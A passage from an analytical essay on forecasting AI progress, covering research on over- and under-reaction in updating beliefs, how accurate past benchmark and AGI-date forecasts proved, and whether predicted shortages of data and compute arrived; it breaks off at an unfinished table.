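Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, the betting exchange Betfair, and a website's algorithm for predicting baseball games. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) later applied it to what Americans expected to earn.

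| Forecasts | Movement as a percentage of the fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers, 291 geopolitical events | 120% |
| Betfair prices during 286,257 sporting events | 105% |
| Baseball algorithm | 93% |
| Workers' wage expectations | 518% |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than rational updating would predict. Augenblick and Rabin consider it implausible that random reporting errors explain this much excess movement, because the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when a forecaster's real belief is 50%. Much of the excess seems to be a personal trait. Among forecasters who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second. Without the smallest trades, the Betfair figure fell to 101% of the rational benchmark, so the market was much closer to the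 benchmark than the volunteers were.

### What the experiments found

Laboratory studies can measure errors directly because the experimenter knows the right answer. In a classic design from the 1960s, participants know the contents of two bags of poker chips, see some chips drawn from one of them, and estimate how likely it is that the chips came from a particular bag. Suppose one bag is 70% red and the other 30% red, and 12 draws, with each chip put back before the next, produce eight red chips and four blue. The odds in favour of the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.

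In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described people as "conservative" in such tasks, meaning that they revise in the right direction but not far enough (cited in Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020, *Small steps to accuracy*). Someone who said 75% in the example would be conservative.

In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found that people pay too much attention to how extreme evidence looks and too little to its weight, such as the size of a sample. Suppose someone draws chips from a bag chosen at random from two, one with 60% red chips and the other with 40% red and the rest blue. Drawing three red chips out of three makes it 77% likely that the bag is the mostly red one. Drawing ten red and seven blue makes it equally likely, because only the difference between the numbers of red and blue chips matters. Drawing 19 red and 14 blue raises the probability to 88%, but this sample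 looks much less impressive than three out of three because only 58% of it is red.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suspected that the poker-chip studies had found under-reaction because they used only fairly strong evidence. In their main experiment, 500 participants saw one card and estimated the probability that it came from a green deck, which had more spades than diamonds, or a purple deck, which had more diamonds than spades. The proportion of spades in the green deck equalled the proportion of diamonds in the purple one, so after a spade, the correct probability for green was that same proportion. The experimenters used 16 different proportions, some barely above 50%.

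Participants under-reacted when p was two-thirds or more and over-reacted when it was below 60%. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. An early draft by Augenblick and colleagues fits a curve to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, p / (1 − p). The table shows what the curve implies for a typical participant.

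| Right answer | Answer on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

The explanation is that people usually know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat it as moderately strong. In line with this, the errors were larger among people who scored badly on a reasoning test and smaller among those with more practice at the task. The misjudgement also led participants to buy too many weak pieces of evidence and too few strong ones when they could buy up to three.

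Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern outside card games. They asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a made-up game progressed. Early baskets are weak evidence of who will win and late ones are strong evidence, but fans over-reacted in the first quarter and under-reacted in the fourth. Prices for options on the S&P 500 share index also moved too much when the outcome was months away. In the last two weeks, their movement matched the fall in uncertainty or was smaller.

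This would suggest that AGI forecasters over-react, since most daily AI news is weak evidence about an event that may be decades away. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that economic forecasters in surveys also mostly over-react, and more so at longer horizons. But they under-react more when what they are forecasting is persistent, meaning that a change today tends to last. Progress in AI looks persistent, because a capability that one model demonstrates rarely disappears from the next. The two tendencies conflict for AGI, and the surveys don't settle which is stronger.

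### A vivid demonstration and a slow shortage

None of these studies compared a striking demonstration with a slowly building shortage, so applying them to capability and bottleneck evidence is an inference.

Griffin and Tversky's result suggests that forecasters will react too much to demonstrations and too little to shortages. A video of a robot cooking dinner is impressive, but it is a tiny sample. The evidence for a shortage of transformers for power stations is spread across hundreds of delivery times and order books, none of which is memorable.

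Rare and serious shortages may be particularly easy to miss. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people don't realise how strongly two weak signals of a rare event can together support it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that a power shortage will halt AI development. She reads two independent reports, each ten times as likely if the shortage is coming. The first raises her estimate to 9%, and the second should raise it to 50%. If she treats the second report as merely confirming that the risk is about 9%, her estimate will be far too low.

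Augenblick and colleagues' theory also assumes that people notice the evidence and know which way it points, which may not be true for shortages. A new benchmark record usually meets both conditions. A report of scarce chips may go unnoticed, and it is less clear whether it should lengthen or shorten timelines, because enormous demand for AI can make chips scarce. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to stay too close to their earlier beliefs when the direction of the evidence is ambiguous.

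But a vivid demonstration can be strong evidence. If an AI system learned an unfamiliar job over several months, a forecaster might reasonably consider that result 20 times more likely if AGI was near than if it was far off. On the fitted curve, she would respond as if it were only about eight times more likely, which is a large under-reaction to a capability.

Shortages can also produce the opposite error. Twelve monthly reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, should together double the odds of a delay. Someone who over-reads each one as the curve predicts would more than triple them. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people under-react to the number of signals, so someone who reads all 12 reports at the end of the year may revise too little. A specialist who follows the electricity industry every month could therefore worry too much about a shortage, while a general forecaster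 who looks up the figures once a year could worry too little.

### Accurate forecasters take small steps

Atanasov and colleagues studied how 515 forecasters revised their predictions in a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters answered 481 questions, which typically stayed open for about three months. On average, each person made only two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at each revision.

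The researchers split the forecasters at the median for how often and how far they revised their forecasts, then scored them on a separate set of questions. The Brier scores in the table run from 0 to 2, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Style of revision | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 |
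| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 |

Small steps and frequent revision seem to help for different reasons. Forecasters who took small steps made more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but improved as news came in. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

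Despite this finding, deliberately making smaller revisions can hurt accuracy. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. By this measure, forecasters under-reacted slightly, and 65% of them would have scored better with larger revisions.

This seems to contradict Augenblick and Rabin, who found too much movement in data from the same tournament. Atanasov and colleagues ran a version of that test and also found excess movement, nearly all of it among people who took large steps. One error could produce both results. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, a forecaster who gives too little weight to what she already knew revises too much with each new report, yet ends up less certain than she should be. Neither paper shows that this happened in the tournament, but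 it would explain why bigger steps improved the final scores of people who were already moving too much.

The tournament's organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training that covered base rates and combining sources. The trained participants' revisions were 12% smaller on average, and their forecasts were more accurate. Because the assignment was random, this is some evidence that the training caused both differences.

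Atanasov and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to fields where large shifts are common, such as drug trials, which release data in a few highly informative steps. AI may be one of those fields, so a forecaster who moved her AGI date by only a few months after ChatGPT may have been careful or may have reacted too little to important news.

### Did Metaculus's AGI date drift?

In the year to spring 2023, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier, and many of the revisions were in the same direction. Forecasters seem to have under-reacted, revising gradually when they should have made the whole change at once.

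Some people extrapolated the trend in the forecasts to predict when AGI would arrive. Commenters on an online forum fitted a straight line to the community's predicted dates and found that they moved 5.5 years earlier with each calendar year. On that line, the predicted date would meet the present in October 2025. A steeper line starting in 2022 gave October 31, 2023. Extending the 26-year fall at the same pace gives August 2023. All of these dates passed without AGI, and the community's date stopped falling steeply after spring 2023.

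The same commenters noticed that the date had drifted later during 2021, so extrapolating that trend would also have failed, predicting further delay just before the largest move towards earlier dates. They disagreed about whether the chart showed a steady slide or one abrupt drop in early 2022 followed by noise. Only a steady slide suggests under-reaction, since a rational forecaster would also move the date abruptly after important news.

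Even a steady shift toward earlier dates could be rational, for the same reason as in the politician's campaign. Suppose forecasters in 2022 thought that making language models larger might stop improving them at any time, and that AGI would then be decades away. Each month without a stall would justify a somewhat earlier date. The revisions would all go in the same direction because the stall, though possible, never happened.

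The drift rule also doesn't apply directly to the median, which is the number Metaculus publishes. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance in 2050, and will find out next year which it is. Her median is 2030. Next year it will be 2030 or 2050, with an average of 2038, so she can rationally expect it to rise by eight years on average. Her mean is 2038 now and will be 2038 on average next year, as the rule requires.

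When a forecast distribution has a long tail of late dates, its mean is later than its median, so the median should on average move later over time. Metaculus's distribution has such a tail, which makes its rapid move to earlier dates in 2022 and 2023 more surprising. The mean can't easily replace the median as a measure, because it is undefined for anyone who thinks AGI may never arrive.

The test also can't be applied directly to dates, because it judges whether a movement is large by relying on the fact that probabilities stay between 0% and 100%, and dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, there is some situation in which a rational forecaster would be very likely to produce it. Without knowing how uncertain the forecasters were at each point, nobody can say that a move of 26 years was too big or too slow.

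The probability of AGI by a fixed date would be easier to test. Suppose the community's probability for AGI by 2040 had risen from 10% to 70%. Because a rational forecast has no predictable drift, the chance of it ever rising that far from 10% is at most one in seven. Such a rise is unusual but doesn't show that the forecast was irrational. It adds only 0.36 to the movement, and a series starting at 10% would need about 1.6 to fail Augenblick and Rabin's test. A convincing test of whether forecasters react too much or too little would need the same calculation for many technologies whose dates depend on different news, and most of those questions would have to resolve first.

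## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been, and which reasoning did better?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but forecasters have predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and opinion poll results for particular years. Where the outcomes are known, most groups greatly underestimated AI progress in 2021 and 2022. Forecasts for 2025 were closer, and some were too high.

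### Two benchmarks that moved too fast

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Two of its questions were about the benchmarks MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
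| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters expected the MATH score to rise by about six points, but it rose by 43. According to Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's blog, they had considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The miss looked worse because Google published Minerva, the record-setting model, on the last day of the forecast period.

Extending the trend in MATH scores would not have produced a better forecast. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset," which introduced the benchmark in early 2021, reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. It concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just larger models. The trend and the lack of such algorithms therefore both supported a low forecast. Size alone may indeed not have been enough, since Minerva also had extra training on mathematical text.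 But a forecaster who correctly identifies a bottleneck still has to judge how soon someone will overcome it.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the contest's forecasters did, and he believed most of his colleagues expected less still. His view of his colleagues is only an impression, because Planned Obsolescence found no other researchers who had written down their predictions. However, the forecasters somewhat overestimated progress on a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers resist pictures altered to fool them.

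Some forecasts improved in the next round. In mid-2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for the following summer. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Sarma and colleagues report that his forecasts and Metaculus's were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most. All of these forecasters could have seen the jump on MATH, so the news alone did not correct Hypermind's forecasts.

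### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The table gives the probabilities participants assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

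| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each figure is the probability a group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated group's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because results would land above its median forecast as often as below. The superforecasters' four figures average 9.7% and the experts' 24.6%. However, all four outcomes depended on better language models, so the outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

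The experts did better on AI, but perhaps because they were more optimistic rather than because they understood it better. The tournament's climate experts were also more optimistic than its superforecasters, and this made their forecasts less accurate. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median expert expected a price of $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

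The institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing trend extrapolation against judgement, but its comparison is weak evidence about AI. Many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Simple rules do well on both, but a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on the MATH benchmark.

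### Researchers' dates for particular tasks

AI researchers' dates for specific tasks looked excellent in one AI Impacts survey and poor in the next. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. The blogger Scott Alexander checked the predictions in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six tasks had come earlier than the median date, six were late or overdue, and AI became able to write the essay in exactly the predicted year. Only one outcome was far outside the expected range. AI had not beaten the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds*, though the researchers had been 90% sure it would by then. Planned Obsolescence adds that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming faster.

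AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022. By Alexander's count, AI had done nine of the tasks by 2023, all ahead of the new median dates. Researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being done so early. Three of the nine were already done when the survey went out. For example, the AI Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median answer for that task was 2027. ChatGPT did five more within about three months of the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

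The check came too early to be entirely fair. No median date in the 2022 survey was before 2024, so a check in 2023 could find tasks that had arrived early but none that were late. Even so, if the researchers had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 tasks should have arrived that early, and eight did. The grading is also subjective. Alexander counts transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as done when he scores the 2016 survey, but not when he scores the 2022 one.

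Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable and would choose the same wait in any year. This would have moved their dates six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median date moved three years later, halfway between that and no change. The habit caused little error in 2016 because the tasks were still some years away, but by 2022 several were only months away. If this explanation is right, the 2016 survey's success was partly luck. Respondents in 2022 were also poor at predicting which tasks would come first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual one.

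Experienced forecasters seem to find AI harder than other subjects too. Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus's predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 on his scoring scale across all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The margin may be smaller because Metaculus asked harder questions about AI.

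### A closer year, with errors both ways

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict how far AI would get by the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through X and its own newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. These figures come from Epoch AI's review of the survey.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
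|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
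| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The last column covers the roughly one-third of respondents who also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. The seven percentages average 77%, so these people judged their own uncertainty fairly well, except on revenue.

The median forecast for Cybench was far too low. Many respondents had argued from how hard the tasks were instead of extending the benchmark's past trend. A task's difficulty matters to a forecast only because it affects how fast models improve, and these respondents rarely estimated that rate.

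Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified because of their arguments for fast progress. They argued that companies competed hard on this benchmark, that reasoning models suited it, and that scores usually climb quickly in the steep part of an S-curve. The median forecast was seven points too high. The score rose only nine points from its starting value, so a forecast of no change would have been almost as accurate. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast required one model to solve more problems than all of them combined. Faulty problems may also have held scores down, although Epoch AI doubted this at the time.

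The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The median of the earlier forecasts was around 30% too low, and the median of the later ones was around 10% too high. The demonstration therefore improved the forecasts, even though people overreacted slightly. Part of the overshoot may have arisen because OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, where the best figure for o3 was 18.7%.

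Revenue was the largest miss, and extending the trend did not prevent it. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, but it grew about 4.8 times. Applying the forecast growth to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, so the stale figure accounts for somewhat under half of the miss, and faster growth than forecast accounts for the rest.

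Cotra finished third in the survey despite making similar errors. On Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Many of the low forecasts for chemical, biological and nuclear threats came from people who doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts. That doubt may have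 been partly right even though the forecasts were wrong, since Active Site's trial found no measurable help from mid-2025 models.

### Progress on tests and progress in use

Forecasters also expected AI to have some effects sooner than it did. In the AI Digest survey, they predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. A few predicted more than 5%, because they expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public within a year.

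Experts made a more important mistake about METR's 2025 trial of AI tools with experienced software developers. They predicted that the tools would make the developers faster, but METR found that the developers worked more slowly with them. METR later found a small speed-up with newer tools, which it considered an underestimate. The experts may therefore have been right that AI tools would speed up developers, but wrong about how soon.

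Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. The developer trial fits this view well, but revenue doesn't, because customers paid almost twice as much for AI as a group with unusually short timelines had expected.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP experts' forecasts have been too low on the questions with early results. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 has since scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

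A reader commenting on that post gave a reason to be cautious about the score. The test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and each extra answer adds almost seven percentage points. The best earlier models had each solved one problem but had solved three between them, so the improvement over what AI could already do was smaller than a jump from one to five suggests.

By May 2026, METR's 80% time horizon had passed the public's median forecast of three hours for the end of the year and had nearly reached the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters. If it grew from there at only the older pace, doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year, nearly twice what either experts or superforecasters expected.

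When the best recorded score on FrontierMath was 19%, LEAP's median forecast was 75% by the end of 2030. The best score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the predicted rise happened in about six months. Progress would have to slow a great deal for the forecast to be right, though it could still slow as scores approach the maximum.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

LEAP's experts may also have underestimated AI's progress in original mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents an internal AI system's solution to one of these problems. The proof shows that the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid can become infinite in a finite time.

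According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI had around 10,000 AI agents working on the problem at once, and they solved it after 88 hours. It took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, and verify it.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved but calls the result controversial. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University published a study showing that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. It therefore looks likely that the problem has been solved, but mathematicians were still trying to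 follow the argument at the end of October.

On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, part of another Millennium problem, but it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified, and a Navier–Stokes result, apparently separate from OpenAI's, that nobody outside the team had checked. Mathematicians disagree about how much such proofs are worth when no person has read them in full.

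LEAP's question may take years to resolve if it depends on the prize. The Clay Institute requires a two-year wait, so it can't award the prize for OpenAI's proof before September 2028, and OpenAI says it won't seek the prize.

If the proof holds, the panellists who gave high probabilities will have been right, partly for the reason they gave. Many cited Demis Hassabis's remark that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, which turned out to be this one. A solution came 20 months later from a rival company. Many panellists who gave low probabilities relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years, but for nearly all of that time no AI system could contribute to research mathematics.

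Other forecasts of mathematical ability would also turn out to be much too late. The median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066 in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. Cotra predicted, with about 80% confidence in each case, that AI would still be unable to do five tasks by the end of 2026. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish.

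### What the comparison can show

The record gives some support to trend extrapolation over arguments from difficulty, but not consistently. Arguments from difficulty misled people about Cybench, and probably about the Millennium problems. They would have been more accurate about robotics, which researchers in 2016 expected to advance faster than it did. Trend extrapolation failed on MATH in 2021, and also on revenue, because growth sped up.

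No study randomly assigned people to a style of reasoning. Forecasters who extrapolate may also know more about AI or spend longer on their answers, and either could explain greater accuracy. A randomised experiment is feasible, since the organisers of the geopolitical tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied randomly chose who received forecasting training. Researchers could show half of a panel a chart of past AI scores and the other half a list of obstacles, then compare the accuracy of their forecasts.

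People with short timelines did not make better forecasts in 2025. On the five benchmarks, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had +0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and the gap between the groups could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.39). Some people with short timelines did rank high among the 413 forecasters, including the AI Futures Project's Jonas Vollmer (10th), Thomas Larsen (16th) and Daniel Kokotajlo (41st). These three did particularly well on Cybench. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. They had overestimated progress on both.

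The AI Futures Project suggests that, naively, human-level AI is on track for about 2030, because a group whose median forecast was that year predicted benchmark scores accurately. But respondents who gave later dates were just as accurate. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much the scores matter. Ege Erdil, for example, expects AGI to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

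A revision that looks like an overreaction can later prove justified. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved about 20 years earlier, then drifted back by about 15. The date moved earlier again around April 2022, when Google's PaLM showed that models were still improving as they got larger. One forecaster wrote at the time that the need for theoretical breakthroughs no longer blocked progress. Alexander thinks Metaculus users overreacted to GPT-3. But if the community's recent dates of 2027 or 2028 prove about right, the first revision was justified and reversing it was a mistake.

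Nearly all the scored forecasts cover years when AI advanced quickly, which favours anyone who forecast high, whatever their reasoning. If progress has a 20% chance of stalling each year, a forecaster is right to allow for that. But there is still a 33% chance of five years without a stall, and a forecaster who ignored the risk would then usually score better.

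## Did shortages of data, compute and power arrive when predicted?

Forecasters who allow for a stall in AI progress usually have a cause in mind, such as a shortage of text, computing power ("compute") or electricity. Several have predicted when these shortages would occur, so their warnings can be checked. A limit may arrive later than predicted, developers may find a way round it, or it may hold and slow progress. Only a limit that holds, or takes time to get round, justifies a later date for AGI.

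### How much text is there?

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that AI developers would use up the world's high-quality text before 2026, and warned that this might slow progress. According to a summary by Epoch, the research group behind the paper, high-quality text would run out in mid-2024 if datasets kept growing at their past rate, with a 90% range from mid-2023 to autumn 2025. A second projection, based on the growth of computing power, gave early 2024.

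In 2024 the team revised its estimates and moved the date to 2028. The revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (first posted in 2022), estimates the stock of text on the web in year y as:

S = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

Here N is the number of pages that search engines index, B is the average number of bytes of text per page, T is the number of tokens per byte, and g is yearly growth, which the team estimates at 0% to 10%. With 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes a page and one token for every four bytes, S comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

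Villalobos and colleagues assume that only 10% to 40% of that text is worth training on, and that training on it repeatedly has the same effect as having three to five times as much. With middle values for both, the usable text is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens.

Datasets for large language models had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, a dataset would reach 400 trillion tokens in just under four years. The paper combines this trend with a projection in which limited computing power slows the growth of datasets after about 2030. Its median estimate for when the text runs out is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers "overtrain", giving a small model extra text so that it is cheaper to run, the text would run out a year or two earlier.

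The use of text grows so quickly that even large errors in the estimated stock make little difference to the date when it runs out. The highest estimate of the stock, S, is 16 times the lowest, but the extra text would last only about three years. A four-year revision to the date therefore implies a very large change in the estimate of usable text.

The new view came partly from 2023 research that found carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked sources such as books. Jaime Sevilla, a co-author, told Semafor in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that broader kinds of data might be enough to keep up the pace. On this account, the 2022 paper got the limit wrong because it defined useful text too narrowly.

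A stricter definition of useful text might make the 2022 date look more accurate, but without resolution criteria for "high-quality text", nobody can say which definition to use. Either way, AI kept improving after 2024, so the date was a poor guide to when progress would slow.

Dario Amodei's forecast has held up better. According to Villalobos and colleagues, he said in 2023 that there was a 10% chance that AI systems would stop scaling up for lack of data.

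### The slowdown of late 2024

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet.

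Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, described the further problem that more and more websites were blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies. The formula for S ignores such blocks, which could shrink the usable stock even while the web grew. But one of Jones's interviewees doubted that anyone at the large AI companies was panicking.

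By then OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. Developers put more effort into reinforcement learning and into letting models do more computation before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of improvement comes from methods applied after pretraining, with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science.

A few months before the scare, Villalobos and colleagues had already described AI-generated data as one of the most promising answers to a shortage of text, though they were unsure how much it would help in subjects without checkable answers. That is still unclear. METR's time horizon for software tasks has grown faster since 2024 than it did before, but in METR's November 2026 tests models remained weak on work that needs judgement. The shortage of text may have shifted progress towards checkable subjects without slowing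 it overall, although those subjects might have advanced first anyway.

A shortage of text also may not have been the problem in late 2024. Bengio and colleagues find that using more computing power for pretraining still improves models. Companies may have switched to reinforcement learning because it gave them more improvement per dollar, which would have been a good reason to switch even if they had plenty of text.

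Working around a shortage can itself take time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) considers a developer who uses one model to write the training text for a model ten times larger. Producing text of high enough quality would roughly double the computing power needed. With training runs growing fourfold a year, that would mean a delay of about six months.

Researchers still disagree about whether data will become a limit. The developers of some of the largest models don't publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders might not know if one had reached 400 trillion tokens. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers predicting that a shortage of good data will hold AI back, and another arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. By their figures, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold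 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If most of that gain came from using data better, it would roughly offset the 2.4-fold yearly growth in demand for text.

### What superforecasters expected of compute

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters predicted several of the quantities that determine how much computing power developers can afford, including spending on the largest training runs. The Forecasting Research Institute put these forecasts into Cotra's Biological Anchors model and kept her estimates of how much computation transformative AI needs. The table, based on *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, shows the resulting chance that developers will be able to afford enough computing power for transformative AI.

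| Inputs to the model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters', 2022 | 3% | 20% | 61% |

The required computation is the same in both rows, so the gap exists because the superforecasters expected less computing power to be affordable. The teams' written reasons for late AI dates included a possible shortage of training data and a suspicion that current trends were unsustainable.

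Spending has since grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic started small, but OpenAI's spending is also growing fast, tripling every year. This growth makes 3% look low compared with Cotra's 8%. But nobody can check either figure before 2030, and the model's estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs may be wrong.

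Compute also seems to explain only part of the superforecasters' caution. The model gives them a 35% chance of affordable computing power by 2070. When the institute asked them directly about transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, they gave a 3.8% chance. They may have expected other obstacles to remain once computing power was affordable, or they may not have believed the model.

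### Epoch AI's four limits

Epoch AI asked in 2024 whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would make them about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The table shows Epoch AI's range of estimates for the largest run possible under each limit.

| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
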